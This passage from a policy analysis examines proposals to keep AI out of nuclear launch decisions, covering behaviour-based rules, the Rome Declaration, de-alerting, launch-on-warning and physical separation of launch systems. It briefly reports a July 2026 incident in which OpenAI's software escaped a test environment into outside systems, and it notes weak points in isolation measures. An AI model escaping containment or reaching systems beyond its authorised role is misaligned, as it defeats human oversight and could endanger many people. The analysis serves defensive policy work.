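Functions are hard to separate, however, as Long's example of the president's Black Book shows. Su and colleagues note that a ban might have to include every aircraft, missile or drone that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because a state could otherwise call an autonomous nuclear weapon conventional. Militaries would strongly resist this, since it would restrict many weapons that will never carry a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues consider blanket bans on capabilities unlikely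 as long as states see an advantage in having those capabilities. As an alternative, they suggest rules on behaviour, which would let a military own a system but restrict what it does with it.

### Protected time to decide

In 2025, an assembly of Nobel laureates in Chicago issued a declaration that proposed ways to keep human control and preserve decision time in a nuclear crisis. On 16 July 2026, a second assembly of more than 200 laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders adopted the Rome Declaration. According to the European Leadership Network, it calls for meaningful human control, more time for decisions, better communication in crises and fail-safe reviews. It also calls for a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control and launch systems".

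The word "reckless" would cause the same problem in a treaty as "critical" does in the 2022 pledge, because every government would consider its own use of AI careful. The request for more time is easier to turn into policy. The European Leadership Network recommends de-alerting, or keeping weapons in a condition that makes them slower to launch, which India has urged at the UN since 1998. De-alerting would reduce the danger from any false alarm, whether or not AI caused it.

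Governments that plan to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive will object that missiles that take longer to launch could be destroyed in their silos. They can add that taking missiles off alert might make a crisis worse, since a state that began to ready them again would appear to be preparing an attack. Submarines weaken the first objection because they would probably survive to retaliate, but not every nuclear-armed state has a reliable submarine force.

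Military policy is also moving the other way. Su and colleagues find that states seem more attached than before to the option of launching on warning. They quote a retired Chinese missile officer who says that China can react within a few minutes and retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. Kahn and colleagues also cite reports that in the war against Iran, an American AI system got targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that the United States used this speed to strike thousands of targets in a short period.

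### Keeping AI away from launch systems

The fourth proposal is to deny AI any technical means of launching a weapon. Engineers could keep launch systems off any network that AI tools can reach and require codes that only people hold. Some nuclear weapons already have permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching them without the right code. The European Leadership Network calls for layered "firebreaks" that stop AI tools from reaching data or functions beyond their authorised role. It points to the breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's software got out of a test environment and into outside systems. The breach showed that a developer's assurances about how its model will behave are not enough, although it did not show that such a model could break into nuclear command.

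A physical barrier is more reliable than a promise, because it works even if the software behaves unexpectedly or an official ignores the rules. A government can also build one without negotiating. However, other states could not confirm that it existed, and keeping it intact would take constant work. The Federation of American Scientists notes proposals to use commercial systems in the future American command network, which could create new connections. Isolated computers also need updates, and each update is a way into them. Adding an emergency switch to shut the system down would create another risk, because an enemy would try to trigger it just before attacking.

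Separation would mostly enforce the narrow promise that machines will not launch weapons by themselves. Warnings would still have to reach the president, and AI could have helped produce them. If the president believed a false warning and entered his codes, separation would not stop the launch, because it is designed to let his orders through.
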